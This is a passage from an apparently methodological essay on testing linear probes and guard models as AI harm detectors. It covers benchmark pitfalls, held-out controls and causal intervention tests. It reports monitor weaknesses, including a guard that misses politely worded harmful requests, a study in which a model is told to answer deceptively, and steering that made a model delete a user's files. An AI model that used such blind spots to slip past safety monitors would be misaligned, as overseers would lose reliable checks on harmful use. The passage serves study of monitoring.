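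Tsatsos then applied the same probes to Cui, Chiang and colleagues' *OR-Bench* (2024), which has 1,319 "hard" prompts that sound harmful but are labeled safe, and 655 toxic prompts. The text classifier, also trained on XSTest, scored 0.640. The last three columns give the share of prompts flagged at the probe's default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of harm.

| Base model | XSTest AUC | OR-Bench AUC | Toxic | Hard but safe | Ordinary instructions |
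|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

The margin over text fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the two confidence intervals overlap. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions instead of the hard ones, every probe reached an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. Testing only against ordinary instructions would therefore have made the probes look like excellent harm detectors.

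People wrote the questions in the XSTest benchmark to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The unsafe questions are there for contrast and don't survey the range of harms. For OR-Bench, a language model instead rewrote toxic requests as prompts that should be safe but provoke refusals, and three other models voted on whether each result was safe. OR-Bench's hard subset contains the prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models from different families refused.

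Selecting prompts by refusal makes them difficult for any detector that relies on how a language model represents harm. If models represent a safe prompt as harmful, a probe that reads this representation accurately will flag the prompt too. False alarms on the hard subset therefore don't prove that a probe responds only to wording. Some of the flagged prompts may also be harmful, since Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8 per cent of the prompts their vote accepted are toxic. Across the full set of 80,000 prompts, that would be up to about 1,400, which is more than the hard subset contains. Models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones, so selecting by refusal would tend to concentrate them in the hard subset.

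XSTest supports the claim that a detector can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words, when the questions are short and clear-cut like those it trained on. OR-Bench is better for estimating how often the detector blocks harmless requests that sound dangerous, although label errors may inflate the figure. That figure, roughly a third, is far too high for a filter that acts alone.

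### Fix the threshold and hold out whole sources

A threshold has to be fixed before anyone sees the test scores, and it may not suit the next dataset. Tsatsos also set one to catch 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts. It caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because their scores were lower. The developer should therefore report the catch rate and the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold for each dataset. Harmless texts that sound alarming should have a separate row, because averaging them with ordinary instructions hides the errors that users would notice most.

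Holding out topics, as Tsatsos did, leaves the author's style in both the training and the test set. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out whole datasets instead. The benchmark combined 105,000 prompts from 18 public sources. Six sources were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to know the label. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when prompts from every source appeared in training, and 0.912 when the test source was left out. This drop means that the separation between malicious and harmless prompts fell by about half. On three other models, AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

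The 0.912 figure combines scores from separate probes, one trained for each held-out source, so differences in their scales may explain part of the drop. But accuracy on individual sources also fell, by up to 25 points. A classifier could also identify a prompt's source from Llama's hidden states 89 per cent of the time.

Fomin tried deleting the source information, but removing the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered accuracy on held-out sources by 1.75 points on average. Removing 16 random directions, repeated ten times, changed it by about 0.02 points. The directions for source and harm apparently overlap, so removing the source directions also removes some information about harm.

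*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) kept the held-out sources but ranked every malicious set against the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes the AUCs easier to compare. It also reported results for each source and the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. On Llama, adding an instruction to read the message carefully hardly changed the average AUC but cut the AUC on one source from 83 to 63 per cent.

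David and Fomin's main experiment tested the wording that a developer adds to the prompt. Asking Llama to classify the message as malicious or benign before the probe read its hidden state raised the average AUC by 3.8 points. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised the average by 3.6 points. A developer who had tested only the meaningful instruction might have credited the gain to the model evaluating the message for malice. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probe reads harmfulness itself.

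### Three controls side by side

Yu and colleagues' study of social attribution shows how to report several controls together. Its probes predicted intention and four other attributes, such as whether a person in a story could foresee the outcome or had a duty to prevent it. For the constructed stories, each test held out one of eight settings, such as a company or a laboratory. The study trained separate probes on the Chinese and English versions, so no probe was trained on a translation of a test story.

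Every probe had three controls, which used the same splits, type of classifier and measure. The measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rates for the two classes and has a chance level of 50 per cent.

| Control | What it tests | Result in five models |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled training labels | Whether the fitting procedure alone produces a signal | Near 50% |
| Random projection to 64 dimensions | How much survives compression | Generally below the full probe |
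| Character sequences from the story | What the text gives away | Below the full probe at most layers in the three larger models, not uniformly in the two smaller ones |

The probes approached 90 per cent for intention and duty in the larger models. Yu and colleagues plot the probe and all the controls for every layer and attribute, so readers can see where the text does as well as the probe. They also state that the random projection is not a chance baseline, because it keeps part of the hidden state. A table of the values at the chosen layer would have made the margins easier to compare, and repeating the random projection many times would have shown how much its results vary.

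Their text control received only the story, while the language model also received the question, which named the person to judge. In one example, a general orders a strike without knowing that workers are inside the building, and a platoon leader who does know chooses the target. The text classifier gets identical input for both people, so it cannot be right about both. A harm study could easily make the same mistake with a safety monitor by giving the text classifier only the user's last message when the hidden states also reflect the system instructions and earlier turns.

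The main probes also had an advantage over the text control because they read the hidden state after the model had written out its reasoning, which the control never received. Yu and colleagues rightly checked whether this mattered by probing the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Those probes averaged 73.8 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent after the reasoning, so words in the reasoning are unlikely to explain the results.

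## Test whether the model uses what the detector reads

If a detector beats text-only classifiers on matched pairs, the hidden states probably carry information about harm beyond the wording. This doesn't show that the model recognises harm, because recognition depends on what the later layers do with that information, and the detector's score doesn't depend on those layers.

Let M be a number that measures some behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" when asked whether a request is dangerous. A small change Δ to the hidden state changes M by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient of M, the direction in which M rises fastest. A linear detector's separation depends on its weights w and on δ, the difference between the class means, but not on g. If g·w is zero, a small push along w leaves the model's answer unchanged, even if the detector's AUC is 0.99. *The Dead Salmons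 of AI Interpretability* describes four basic failure modes of interpretability research, one of which is measuring that a concept is linearly decodable and reporting that the network computes it.

### Networks keep information they never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case where the network could not have needed the information. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The control networks trained only on the 69,652 pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense was constant and could not help with the task. Other networks trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

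Probes then predicted tense from each network's sentence vectors. For one architecture, they were right 82.8 per cent of the time on the control network and 82.9 per cent on the mixed-tense network, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When networks trained on the full dataset started from random word vectors, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random starting vectors, the probes were about as accurate on the control network as on the mixed-tense network (63.1 against 63.8 per cent).

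An artificial task gave the same result. The network's task was to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information. Large language models have thousands of coordinates per token, so they presumably have room for plenty of it.

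### Remove a property and watch the model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that a classifier can detect in its hidden states. They trained a linear classifier to find a property in the final hidden states, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no new classifier did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT's word accuracy was 94 per cent.

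| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Part of speech clearly matters for predicting words. The start of a phrase does not seem to, although a probe detects it with accuracy well above the 59 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common label. Across six properties, probe accuracy and damage had a rank correlation of 0.085. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a good probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the property.

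That result also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while random deletion lowered it only to 57.5.

The random control later exposed a flaw in the deletion method. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations, and the procedure deleted 779 directions. BERT's hidden states have only 768 coordinates, so deleting 779 random directions leaves nothing. Word accuracy was 4.7 per cent after the random deletion and 8.7 per cent after the fitted one, so the comparison cannot show whether BERT uses grammatical relations. A more precise method deletes one direction per label, 41 in this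 case. Accuracy was 79.5 per cent with this method and 94.0 per cent after deleting 41 random directions, so the fitted deletion again reduced accuracy more than the random one.

Deleting a property can also have no clear effect even when the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons* notes that other pathways may compensate for the loss, and these methods delete only linear information. A clear effect is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses the property than a missing effect is that it doesn't.

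### Push along the detector's direction

For a harm detector, adding a vector is often more convenient than deleting one. A workable test has five steps:

1. Choose the behaviour and predict the change before the first run. For example, show the model harmless texts, ask whether each could hurt someone, and take M as the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The prediction is that a push towards harm raises M.
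2. Replace the hidden state h with h + αu, where u is the detector's direction scaled to length 1 and α is the distance between the class means.
3. Do a sham run through the same code with α = 0.
4. Repeat the push with 200 random directions of length 1 and the same α.
5. Repeat everything with −α.

The sham run catches changes caused by the code, such as different rounding. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) guards against such changes by generating both arms of each comparison with the same implementation. It also deletes a direction that had failed an earlier check, in a model where the deletion should have no effect. If behaviour still changed, the deletion would be disturbing the model more generally.

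Predicting the sign of an effect matters because a real effect can be the opposite of the one expected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) subtracted a direction that distinguishes repeated from non-repeated text, to test whether it was causing a model's below-chance accuracy. If it was, accuracy should have risen. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.230 at the strongest setting, while random directions left it roughly unchanged. The direction therefore affected the model but was not causing the below-chance accuracy.

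Random directions make good controls because they hardly overlap with the one under test. In Qwen3-4B, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and a learned one. But a random push of the same length may disturb the model much less than the real one if later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. A better control adjusts α for each random direction until the model's next-token probabilities change as much as they do under the real push.

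When a test deletes a fitted direction from a hidden state, the control should subtract a vector of the same length as the one the deletion removes. Deleting a random direction may be too weak a control, because it removes a component of length only about |h|/√d from a hidden state h with d coordinates, and deleting the fitted direction may remove a much longer one.

### Disturbance looks like an effect

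A strong push in any direction can change what a model writes. To second order, the push changes M by

M(h + αu) − M(h) ≈ α g·u + ½α² uᵀHu,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term averages zero over random directions and changes sign with α. The second keeps its sign and generally does not average zero, so random pushes can shift behaviour systematically, and the shift grows with the square of their size. Taking half the difference between the results for +α and −α cancels the second term. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, pushes along a direction that predicts correct answers had effects that depended on their size and not their sign, so the paper did not count the direction as a causal handle.

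*The Pain Axis* (2026) shows how large this disturbance can be. A model had to delete either a user's poems and family photos or a spam folder. The unmodified model never deleted the personal files. It deleted them 94 per cent of the time with a "pain" vector added, but also 19 per cent of the time with a random one. Compared only with the unmodified model, the random vector's effect would look like a meaningful finding. The paper used 100 matched random directions, enough to show that the pain vector's effect was far outside their usual range.

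A change in the output text is even weaker evidence that the model uses a direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ran two experiments with 50 texts each. Deleting a random direction changed 42 texts in the first and 44 in the second, but the behaviour under study still appeared in 19 and 23, compared with 21 and 23 when nothing was deleted. Deleting the fitted direction reduced those counts to 9 and 5. Counting changed texts would therefore have wrongly suggested that the random direction mattered to the behaviour too.

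If a push in a random direction already drives the behaviour to its maximum, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) marks the comparison as inconclusive. Otherwise, it subtracts the random direction's effect from the reported effect.

### Asking models whether something changed

In the August 2026 study *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models during benchmark questions and asked them whether anything had changed. The experimenter therefore knew exactly what had happened inside each model. The study includes over 78,000 measurements on models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters.

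| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Sham run, with the same question and no alteration | The model gives the same answer whatever happens |
| Random direction with a matched effect | The model notices any disturbance, not the particular change |
| Text-only observer, an unaltered copy that sees only the visible text | The text alone gives the answer away |

Mistral-7B reported a change in 95 per cent of its readable answers after a real alteration, but also in 89 per cent after a sham one, so the 95 per cent alone is not evidence of introspection. Qwen2.5-7B never reported a change in either case. Over 11,216 matched pairs from these two models, the reports had an AUC of 0.5007. Ferrara's equivalence test puts the true advantage over chance below 0.0015, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. A smaller comparison of 508 pairs across all eight models also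 showed no detectable advantage.

Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after a random perturbation than after the intended alteration. Phi-4 did so 58 per cent of the time after the random perturbation and 30 per cent after the intended alteration. These rates are rough because only Qwen2.5-7B had a random control matched to the intended alteration's effect on the output. Mistral's control disturbed the output about 40 per cent more than the intended alteration did, and the other six models received random vectors of fixed length.

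The observer was the weakest control. In the main experiment, the question came before the model had written anything, so the observer received only the task prompt and could not test whether altered output revealed the change. The observer also can't replace a sham run. Llama-3.1-8B's reports did no better than chance against the sham, even though its detection scores averaged 0.5 higher than its observer's, a gap that could be mistaken for private knowledge.

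The untrained models' yes-or-no reports did not draw on information that a probe could easily find in their hidden states. Linear probes detected the alteration with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent in Mistral, on 48 held-out examples each, and none of 200 label shuffles did as well. Probes a few layers later made no errors. A copy of Qwen trained to report such changes got all 100 alterations and all 100 shams right.

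Another output, Qwen's stated confidence in its answer, did differ, averaging 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham. Whether a model "uses" information therefore depends on which behaviour one measures, and choosing the behaviour after seeing the results makes a positive finding much easier to get.

### Harm and truth under intervention

The closest test on harm detection used Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to label requests safe or unsafe. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) computed the average difference between the guard's hidden states for blunt and indirect wordings of the same harmful requests, then added this vector to its hidden states for other indirect requests without changing their text. The table shows the share of these requests that the guard flagged.

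| Vector added | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| Random, same length | 28% | 26% |
| Bluntness | 91% | 100% |
| Bluntness, minus its component along the harm direction | 57% | 85% |
| Bluntness, computed from harmless requests | 70% | 96% |

The guard clearly uses bluntness. Without its harm component, the vector still raised the share to 85 per cent, while the guard's score along the harm direction hardly moved. So the verdict can change almost completely with little movement along the direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests. Karne cautions that the test covered only one guard and one kind of intervention, and that other directions may also carry information about harm.

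Given this result, an intervention can show that the model uses a direction, but not that the direction represents what its label says, so the matched texts are still needed.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe in more detail. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break its hidden states into latents. They ranked the latents twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings.

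Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from a broken model. Removing the probe-only latents mostly changed the probe's score. Removing the shared latents did not make Gemma honest, since nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy did not rise.

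Other evidence on harm is more limited. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a direction learned for detecting harm also influences whether two chat models refuse requests. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found effects from moral directions but notes that, without random directions for comparison, it cannot rule out that any disturbance would have similar effects. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) used probes to detect harmful content inside two content guards but leaves the causal test to later work.

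### When prediction is enough

I think a filter only has to catch harmful requests, whatever the model does with the information the filter reads. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations, but steering the model along the probes' directions corrected none of them. A developer can still use such a probe to send doubtful answers to a second check.

However, a filter needs to catch the harmful requests that the protected model would otherwise answer. One of Karne's linear probes had an AUC of 0.91, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate it caught only 21 per cent of the harmful requests that the model answered, compared with 67 per cent of those it refused. For a filter, a test like this is more useful than an intervention, because a feature can causally affect a guard's decisions and still make it miss harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, for example, causally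 relies on bluntness, so it misses politely worded requests.

Claims that the model knows a request is harmful, or that it is suppressing the thought, require the stronger test. The claims about Phi-2 were of this kind.

### A direction that nobody fitted

A random linear adapter's direction w is random, so w belongs in the control group. In 4,096 dimensions, a push along w typically has about 1.6 per cent of the first-order effect of an equally long push along g, so the adapter will almost certainly fail the intervention test, even if its AUC is respectable.

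Both can be true. If the hidden states vary in only ten directions, only the part of w that lies in those directions, about 5 per cent of its length, affects how the score w·h varies. Adding w to the hidden state also changes it in the other 4,086 directions, where the input to later layers otherwise never varies.

A fairer test pushes along the change in hidden state that normally accompanies a higher score. For a linear score this is

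v = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. In practice, one regresses each coordinate on the score, then scales v to the same length for every adapter. A push along v stays within the directions that the model normally uses and may well change its answers. But the vectors from other seeds have the same advantage, so a seed fixed in advance is unlikely to stand out among them.

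Random adapters are more informative as a group. For each of 200 seeds, we can record how well the score separates harmful from harmless texts, keeping the sign, and how much moving the hidden states along v changes the model's judgement of harm. If the hidden states spread equally over a few directions, the correlation between these two measurements across seeds equals the cosine between δ and g within those directions. A high correlation would be good evidence that the frozen model uses the difference the adapters pick up. The result should be credited to the model, since no single adapter contributed anything to it.

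The Phi-2 adapter's dissonance score is a norm, so it has no fixed w. The regression still works if all the texts have the same length. That adapter also takes the final hidden state, where the "Yes" and "No" scores are linear in h, so g is the difference between the output weights for the two words. Anyone with the model can therefore compute g·v without running an intervention.
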